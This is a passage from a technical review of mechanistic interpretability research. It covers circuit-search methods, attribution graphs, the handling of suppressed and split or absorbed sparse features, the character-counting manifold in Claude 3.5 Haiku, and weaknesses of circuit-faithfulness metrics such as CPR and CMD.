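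This idea is close to path patching, which holds all the other heads at their original outputs. Averaging over different witnesses makes the idea more flexible, because some later components can still respond in each test.

Testing every combination of components and witnesses would take far too much computation, so the same paper introduces a search method called JuntaLearner. It gives each attention head a trainable score and repeatedly draws sets of heads, favouring heads with high scores. It noises each set, measures the damage, and adjusts the scores so that damaging sets are more likely to be drawn. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink to tell individual heads apart. In GPT-2 small, the set sizes were 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

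The researchers tested the resulting rankings on five tasks each in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three scores. Necessity is how much removing the circuit reduces performance on the task. Specificity is that reduction minus the average reduction on other tasks. Faithfulness is how much performance the circuit retains alone, though this measure has its own problems. Each score is an average over circuits of different sizes, weighted toward small ones.

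| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gradient estimate of noising | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With its default settings, JuntaLearner barely beats exact noising of one head at a time, which ignores interactions. The tuned version looks better, but the comparison favours it because it uses the settings that scored highest on each measure for each task. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact noising, but it was the slower method on the two smaller models.

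The default settings for GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3 pin no witnesses. Pinning all the eligible witnesses lowered specificity, necessity and faithfulness in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. Training on shrinking sets of heads improved every score in every model compared with training on single heads throughout, so most of the benefit seems to come from testing heads in groups.

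The method for scoring the circuits may partly explain why pinning didn't help more, because it let every component outside the removed set respond normally, including the backups. A ranking that puts the name movers first correctly identifies the heads that normally do the copying, but removing those heads does little damage while the backups can take over. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour therefore needs a different list of heads from someone who wants to know how the model usually produces it.

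### When is it safe to add effects?

The bound on the interaction suggests that additivity is a sound approximation for a single component when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations, or when the later computation is nearly linear between them. A researcher can check this without searching through combinations, because the interaction has only four terms. They come from running the model on the clean prompt, on the corrupted prompt, with the component noised, and with the component denoised. If the interaction is close to zero, the component's effect doesn't depend on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt or the corrupted one.

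The effect of several components isn't always the sum of their separate effects, even in a linear model. Suppose B only passes on what it receives from A. Noising either one lowers the model's score by 10, and noising both also lowers it by 10, so adding the separate effects would count the same influence twice. Noising and denoising agree perfectly for each component, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the double counting. The IOI circuit has many chains like this. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head from one of the groups that feed it, removing either head made the other matter less. The safest test of a proposed group of components is to remove them together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects.

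Very similar prompts can also make effects appear to add up simply by leaving part of the mechanism undisturbed. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, noising and denoising nearly agree, but a name still occurs twice in both versions. Much of the mechanism that detects repetition therefore behaves the same way in both runs, so patching can't reveal its contribution. With these prompts, a noising search for the top 26 heads would miss all four induction heads, including one that ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names.

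## Are features separate units, and do the silent ones matter?

Attribution graphs treat each active feature as a separate unit with its own contribution to later units, much as component circuits treat heads, and they leave out inactive features. A graph can therefore show several features as separate when they are fragments of a single representation, and it can miss cases where the model gives an answer because a feature was inactive.

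### Features that matter because they are off

Only a tiny share of a transcoder's features are active on a typical token, and leaving out the rest makes a graph readable. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes only active features take part in the mechanism behind a response.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study that applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the best-known counterexample. The model has "can't answer" features, and when a prompt asks about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress them. A graph of the answer can show a path from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", but by default it has no node for the suppressed features. This omission matters most when the model makes up an answer, because explaining the hallucination requires explaining why the "can't answer" features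 stayed off.

Researchers found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one naming a known entity, such as Michael Jordan, and the other an unknown one, such as the invented Michael Batkin. They looked at every feature active on at least one prompt of the pair. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they are candidates for the Jordan graph. A researcher can add them to that graph by hand and see which active features suppress them.

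This works only if the researcher already suspects which difference matters. Contrasting Michael Jordan with a famous tennis player would reveal differences between basketball and tennis features, but the "can't answer" features would presumably be inactive on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues admit that needing a hypothesis takes away part of the appeal of attribution graphs, which is that people can explore them without one. They suggest searching automatically for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that removing a single active feature would activate them. Such a search would still miss a feature that two others suppress, if either one alone is enough to keep it inactive. Lindsey and colleagues, in their overview of the field, list finding important suppressive edges as an open problem.

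Moving to global diagrams doesn't solve the problem. To filter out interference weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active together:

$$V_{ij} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} ,$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. Suppose feature $i$ suppresses feature $j$ so reliably that they are never active together. Then $a_i a_j$ is always zero, and the filter removes the connection no matter how strong it is. The more effective the suppression, the less of it the diagram shows.

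### What an edge can't say about a threshold

Features have thresholds, so even the edges between active features don't give the effect of removing one. Consider a unit that outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 4, and nothing if the total is lower. It receives 3 from feature A and 2 from feature B, so its output is

$$\max(0,\; 3 + 2 - 4) = 1 .$$

Removing A leaves a total of 2, and removing B leaves 3. Both totals are below the threshold, so the output is 0 either way. Removing either one therefore changes the output by 1, although A's edge is 3, B's is 2, and the two add up to 5. This is an AND gate, like the ones Chen and colleagues found between heads.

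A JumpReLU unit, as in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, would output 5 here. Removing either input would lower the output by 5, even though the edges would still be 3 and 2.

The edges correctly divide up the unit's input before the threshold, which is all they are meant to do. But they don't show how close the total is to the threshold, and a reader needs to know that to work out what would have happened without A.

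Now suppose the unit receives 5 from A and −3 from C. The total is 2, so the unit is silent and the default graph leaves it out along with both its edges. Without C, the total would be 5 and the unit would be active. C's only effect on this unit is to keep it off, just as known-entity features keep the "can't answer" features off.

### Splitting and absorption

Even among active features, it is often unclear whether each one corresponds to one thing in the model. Larger dictionaries tend to replace a general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation feature might split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that general category.

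Ameisen and colleagues tested this in Haiku by writing twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looking for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the transcoder got larger. A smaller transcoder might therefore have more general features, but it would capture less of the computation.

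Splitting makes it hard to tell whether a model really uses many small rules. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with dedicated "-ent" features. Lindsey and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the model chooses a rhyme by combining these rough rules or whether the transcoder has split up something simpler. Researchers at the company Goodfire faced a similar question when they studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some features they found responded only to starting years ending in a number close to 11. Lindsey and colleagues think this narrowness likely results from how transcoders are trained.

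Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B and found a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and it represented the first letter as well as the word.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates words starting with S from other words. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active as the main feature, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the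 first letter far more than removing any other feature did. When they took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature first, removing the rest of it had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let $p_g$ be the share of inputs on which only the general concept is present, and $p_s$ the share on which a specific concept is present too. With one feature for each concept, the average number of active features is

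$$p_g + 2p_s .$$

If the specific feature represents both concepts and the general one stays silent whenever the specific one is active, the average falls to

$$p_g + p_s ,$$

and the reconstruction is just as accurate. In a toy model with four known concepts, Chanin and colleagues made the general concept present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. For these two concepts, absorption lowers the average from 0.30 active features to 0.25. The autoencoder learned the absorbed version. When all four concepts occurred independently, it recovered each of them perfectly.

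Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average rates of up to about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it only counts cases where the main feature is completely silent and one other feature clearly dominates. However, the measure takes the probe's direction as the standard, and the model may not organise spelling quite as a probe does.

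These experiments used autoencoders, but transcoders are trained under a similar penalty, and Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the problems with their own features, giving the example of a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. In a circuit diagram, absorption can make one mechanism look like two. A graph for a prompt about the spelling of "sharp" might include a "starts with S" node, while the graph for "short" would instead include a feature for that word. A reader could easily conclude that the model spells the two words differently.

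Features can also combine concepts that the model may represent separately. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first. The second autoencoder split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If features share such parts, a graph that draws each feature as a separate node does not show what they have in common.

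### Features that lie on a curve

The strongest evidence that separate features can be pieces of one object comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide where to break a line in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would add ten, including its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a new line.

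Individually, the features looked like rough detectors for ranges of length. Two features on the last word of the prompt seemed to respond to counts of about 35–55 and 45–65 characters. Gurnee and colleagues found ten such features, with overlapping ranges that widened as the count increased. At most counts, two of them were active at once.

This pattern suggested that the features marked points along a curve. To check, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and looked at how the 150 averages were arranged. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variation, and within those dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other. Researchers call a shape like this a feature manifold. The ten features reconstructed the curve quite accurately, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

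Two interventions showed that the model uses this six-dimensional space. Erasing it strongly affected the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the activations within it with the averages for another count changed where the model broke the line.

The curve also explains a step that is awkward to describe with features. The model has to compare the current count with the line width, and certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, do this. In the language of features, the top QK attribution for one such head pairs "the current count is 35–50" with "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". Covering every line width this way would take a long list of pairs. Geometrically, the head does one thing for all of them. Its query-key matrix rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. As a simplified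 version, suppose the counts and widths lie on a circle, with count $i$ at angle $\theta_i$ and width $k$ at angle $\theta_k$. A head that rotates the counts by an angle $\varphi$ computes a score of

$$s = \cos(\theta_k - \theta_i - \varphi) ,$$

which is highest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount, whatever the width is. The head then attends to the previous line break, which tells later layers that the end of the line is near.

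If the count and the width were represented as numbers along a single dimension, the query-key product would multiply them, and the attention score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the limit.

The output of one boundary head isn't enough to determine how much room is left on the line. One head's output, for example, was about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Other heads in the same layer use different rotations, so their outputs change most at other distances, and the sum of all the heads' outputs distinguishes the distances that matter. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. This makes it easy to decide whether to break the line, because a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

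Gurnee and colleagues think that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same object, and that using only the features imposes a "complexity tax", meaning that the explanation is true but more complicated than it needs to be. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in very similar ways, so the ten features aren't an arbitrary choice. However, there was some splitting, with three features covering the same range of about 20 to 45 characters. One responded at every line width, one mainly in text with long lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.

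Still, given the curve, suppressing one of two active counting features would probably move the model's estimate towards the other's range rather than erase the count. Treating the two features as separate causes would then be misleading, because the balance between them is what affects the model.

It is less clear how far this applies to other features. Addition looks like a similar case, since the graphs show lookup tables where other researchers see a helix. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that some of the lookup tables follow from the way threshold units work. Suppose a unit reads two digits and adds up a separate contribution from each, so that its total input for the digits $a$ and $b$ is $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$. Then

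$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4) .$$

If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The unit would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it couldn't mean "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate step, which lookup-table features such as "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" can provide. The same argument applies to the model's neurons, so these features aren't necessarily artifacts of the transcoder.

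### Grouping features by hand

The usual remedy for split features is to merge them into supernodes. Merging the three "Digital" features in the acronym example loses little, because only the word's initial D matters for that prompt and all three features feed the same later nodes.

The rules for merging features into supernodes are loose. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar outputs, or had similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. Even so, their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

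Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Grouping also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism holds across prompts, because different features from the same group may be active on each one. Two researchers could both draw a "say 'during'" node even if the two nodes had no features in common. Grouping also risks circularity, because someone who groups features by their expected roles will tend to get a diagram in which the groups play those roles.

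Automation could reduce the work and the risk. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their output directions or by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) instead groups features by how they respond to new prompts. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five related prompts, and fixed rules sort the features by where they are most active. On the original prompt, one feature looked like a detector for the word "is". On the new prompts, it was active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "say 'capital'".

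The method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting diagram scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A handmade diagram for the same prompt scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it used only 21 features, so the scores don't show that the automatic groups were better chosen.

A swap test gives better evidence of the groups' quality. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one state and amplified those for Texas, then checked whether the model's answer changed to Austin. It did for 40 of the 49 other states with automatic groups for Texas and for 38 with the human-made ones. It never did with random features from the same layers, and it did for only 6 states when they chose features by influence alone. In tests on all pairs of states, the automatic groups succeeded 72.8% of the time. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company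 founders and 18.9% for painters' first names, compared with at most 7.6% for random features.

This is good evidence that the groups contain features with the right meaning, but weaker evidence that each group works as a unit in the model's normal computation. Birardi and Paulo amplified features by a factor of 20 by default. If that failed, they searched for a strength that worked, and they counted a swap as successful if any combination of the city, state and capital groups produced it. They ran the same search for the random features, so the comparison is fair, but ordinary prompts don't activate features this strongly.

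Another option is to train features at several levels of generality, so that "punctuation" and "comma" can both exist. Ameisen and colleagues expect that addressing splitting and absorption will require such a hierarchy. They mention one possible approach, Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues list applying this idea to transcoders as future work.

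### Is a useful approximation enough?

Defenders of sparse features mostly accept these problems, but reply that features only need to be good enough to find mechanisms that other experiments can then test. Lindsey and colleagues compare interpretability tools to microscopes and argue that existing tools, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions.

Interventions give this reply some support. The 18-layer research model, which is smaller than Haiku, completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Its graph shows one path from the words about sport and another from the name. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either group of features greatly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

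The results for addition were more mixed. On "36+59=", Haiku normally answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, which fits the graph's separate paths for the size of the sum and its final digit. The new digit also makes sense, since 8 is the last digit of 9+9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. The graph correctly showed which digit would change, but not its new value.

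The counting study is probably the best argument for using features, because they led to a better description that didn't depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from the features, but couldn't tell what many of the features did until they tested them on artificial text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds similar features in open models and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

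The geometric approach works well for a known quantity such as a character count, which researchers can vary and measure, but they have no obvious scale on which to arrange the features for refusals or for unknown people. For concepts like these, Gurnee and colleagues still relied on features alone.

Their account of counting also led them to a way to disrupt the model's line-break predictions. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend instead to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones were largely code symbols that also drew the heads' attention away from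 the line break.

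## What do tests of published circuits show?

The standard tests of a component circuit are whether it is faithful, complete and minimal. They come from Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification (IOI). Most later work reports only faithfulness, partly because testing it takes one measurement rather than the millions needed for completeness.

### How the three tests work

Let $F(M)$ be the performance of the whole model and $F(C)$ its performance when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, meaning that they replace those activations with substitute values. A faithful circuit has $F(C)$ close to $F(M)$, and a complete one also stays close to the model when researchers remove the same parts from both. Minimality requires every part to be there for a reason. For each part $v$, there must be some set $K$ of the other parts for which

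$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

is large.

Suppose that either A or B alone is enough for a score of 10. The circuit {A} is faithful but incomplete, because the model can still score 10 using B when A is removed. The circuit {A, B} is both faithful and complete. Removing only A from it has no effect, so A looks unnecessary, but removing A after B lowers the score from 10 to 0. The minimality test therefore allows researchers to remove other parts first.

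Many later studies measure minimality as the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. If B is a backup for A, the circuit {A} scores better on that measure than {A, B}, so searches for the smallest faithful circuit leave out backups.

### One circuit, several scores

Faithfulness is usually reported as a ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)} ,$$

where $F(\emptyset)$ is the performance with every part ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the model on average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in 2024 that such scores depend heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. Results from Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, show how large the effect can be for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

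| Circuit | Average activations | Activations from a three-name prompt | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Greedy search (ACDC), 402 connections | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Learned mask (Edge Pruning), about 260 connections | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With average activations as the substitute, the 26 heads match the model closely and the learned mask is far off. With activations from a prompt with three unrelated names, the result reverses. One reason is that the substitute values still take part in the computation, so interaction effects can change the score. Another is that the choice of substitute partly defines the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing one name with a random one, which turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name.

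Researchers also differ in which connections they leave intact. Some keep only those that the search selected. Others keep every outgoing connection of any part that has at least one selected connection, which leaves much more of the model running. In experiments on copying, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping these extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

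In 2024, Shi and colleagues tried to make the tests stricter by turning sufficiency, necessity and minimality into formal statistical hypotheses. A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone, and necessary if the model can't produce the behaviour without it. According to a literature review by Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

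### How a circuit can score above 100%

Some parts of a model make the right answer less likely, like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Suppose the helpful parts raise the logit difference by 5 and the harmful parts lower it by 2, so the model scores 3. A circuit made only of the helpful parts scores 5. If the score is 0 with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is 5/3, or 167%. The circuit does better at the task than the model because it leaves out part of what the model does.

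This complicates comparisons between search methods. The main benchmark for them is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), in which Mueller and colleagues test circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. MIB condenses the results into two summaries. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk .$$

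The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards a circuit for outperforming the full model, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises it. A perfect CMD score is 0. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts of a model that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what it does badly.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on MIB that show CPR can improve greatly without any improvement in CMD. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a basic gradient method had a CPR of 1.20 and the best entry, which combined four methods, had 2.43, but both had a CMD of 0.03.

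Those two numbers can't come from the same circuits, because a curve that averages 2.43 must be at least 1.43 away from 1 on average. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), MIB builds the CPR circuits from the connections with the highest positive scores, but the CMD circuits from those with the largest absolute scores. A method's result in one column therefore doesn't measure the faithfulness of the circuits behind the other.

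The latest method to lead on CPR learns a ranking of the model's parts by testing circuits of random sizes during training. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. A typical circuit with such a score favours the right answer several times as strongly as the model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, adding up 1 − CMD over 12 combinations of model and task, for a best possible total of 12. The released circuits scored 1.0, and circuits from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, scored 9.1. Although they were comparing their method with a rival, they also report that the rival's circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes.

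Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problem of overshooting and point out a second one. CPR gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so half of the weight goes to circuits that contain more than half of the model, though few people would call a subgraph with 70% of the connections an explanation. Even a random ordering scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness climbs from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it.

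Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this weighting can reverse a ranking. They compared two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In one, even the smallest circuits recover the behaviour, while in the other, faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the candidates and then rises above 1. They instead summarise each curve using a logarithmic scale for circuit size and give no credit for faithfulness above 1.

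| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Logarithmic and capped | 0.76 | 0.59 |

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD on the grounds that a method which correctly identifies strongly harmful parts will include them in its small circuits, which lowers their performance and so worsens the method's CMD. This is a fair objection to using CMD to rank search methods. But CMD is closer to the right measure of whether a diagram accounts for the model's behaviour, because a circuit that includes harmful and helpful parts in the right proportion will have a faithfulness near 1.

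### Do circuits make the model's mistakes?

A good average can also hide disagreement on individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits choose the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. With average activations as the substitute, four IOI circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The 26-head circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors and gave the right name on the rest.

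GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong, so these failures barely affect the average. But a circuit can also reproduce wrong answers less well than correct ones when errors are common. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

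The gap might arise simply because errors tend to be close calls, which any small omission can flip. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. In Llama-3.1-8B, one circuit agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers on the science questions but with only 46.7% of the close ones, below its 54.9% for errors. Closeness therefore accounts for the gap in that case, but not in IOI, where a gap remained for every circuit and every kind of ablation they tried.

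They then searched for what the 26-head circuit was missing and selected 63 of 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular kind of position. On new prompts, these additions raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind did less well, as did simply shifting the output towards the wrong name.

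In the traced cases, the omitted heads changed where other heads attended. On one prompt, restoring them changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, which changed the answer from "Sara" to the model's actual answer, "Courtney". On another, they changed the keys, so that a name mover copied "Katie" less and a negative name mover suppressed it more. The original circuit therefore has the right final steps but lacks some of the inputs that occasionally make them go wrong.

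Explaining under 1% of the model's answers takes a lot of extra circuitry. Someone who only wants to know how GPT-2 usually solves the task could reasonably leave it out, but it is needed for diagnosing failures. Changing the search helps only partly. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the weight in a greedy search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement with correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

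### Does a task have its own circuit?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for two properties that the three standard tests don't measure. The first is consistency, which is whether a circuit recurs from one example of a task to the next. The second is specificity, which is whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions.

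For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the highest gradient-based scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing another task's circuit instead.

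| Parts | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers are therefore consistent but not specific. Removing the addition circuit, for example, would typically hurt an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are inconsistent but mostly specific. Only about a thousand neurons recur often enough to enter a task's circuit, but most of these circuits matter much more for their own task than for others. IOI is an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits, so they don't seem to be both consistent and specific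 either.

MLP layers account for much of the overlap between the circuits for different tasks. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLP layers. Zeroing a whole MLP layer removes everything it does for any task, so it unsurprisingly damages performance across tasks. If accuracy falls close to chance whichever circuit is removed, the comparison also can't show whether removing one circuit does more damage than removing another.

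Circuits made only of attention heads look more specific to their tasks. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests, removing the top heads for a task usually damaged that task considerably more than others. But the measured overlap between circuits, meaning the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two circuits together, also depends on the scoring method. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top heads for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.28 when they used the gradient method that Li and Subramani mainly relied on, and 0.12 when they directly measured the effect of noising each head. Some of the apparent sharing between tasks may therefore come from the gradient method's approximation.

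Li and Subramani found a similar result in their own comparison, where the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. When they applied two gradient-based methods to the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and layers had an overlap of only 0.23. The circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Different circuits for the same computation

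If two searches return different circuits, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the circuits may be two descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. They used a copying task in which a model is given random words, then a repeat of the first few, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, because the rule is the same for common and rare words. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran a greedy search three times in each condition on fresh samples, which gave 75 circuits.

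The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and two from different bands by 0.366. The gap is statistically reliable, so word frequency affects which connections the search selects. But this effect is far smaller than the difference between two runs on the same kind of data.

To test whether the differences matter, they then took the connections found in every condition, added those found only for one band, and measured the improvement in accuracy on each band. The improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band the added connections came from, whereas connections specialised for rare words should help mainly with rare words. Only 1% to 2% of the added connections appeared again in repeated runs. Swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands also gave no sign that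 the model handles the bands differently.

Redundancy explains how this can happen, since small differences in the data can decide which of several interchangeable routes a greedy search keeps. Redundancy also means that keeping only the connections found in all five conditions discards every route that has a substitute. This explains why, in the largest model, those connections recovered only 13.7% of the full circuits' accuracy, but adding the ones found in most conditions raised the figure to at least 99%.

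Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these transformers, direct ablations showed that the model used different parts for the two rules, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms. The result for word frequency also held in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement. But both tasks are simple, and neither experiment could detect mechanisms that use the same connections to carry different features.

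Méloux and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained small networks on Boolean functions (rules such as "A and not B") and listed every possible explanation, in a 2025 study that Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could have several interpretations, and a single network could match several algorithms equally well. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. In another study, Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based scores for the same connection varied widely between inputs, so a circuit built from a few examples may depend heavily on the choice of examples.

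### What averaging over positions hides

Most automatic searches decide once whether to keep a connection and apply that decision at every token. Haklay and colleagues argued in 2025 that this hides mechanisms that depend on position. Suppose a connection raises the score by 3 at one token and lowers it by 3 at another. If the search adds these effects, the total is zero and it discards the connection, although the connection matters at both tokens. If a connection matters only at the last token, the search keeps it at every token, and the diagram doesn't show where it matters.

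Position is central to the IOI circuit, in which the induction heads act at the second "John" and the name movers at the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also took position into account when they searched for missing parts, so they could restore a head at one kind of token and leave it ablated elsewhere. Bayat Makou and colleagues either kept or removed each connection at all 21 tokens in a prompt. If the model copied rare and common words through the same connections but at different positions, their circuits would not show the difference.

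### Is the variation in the model or in the method?

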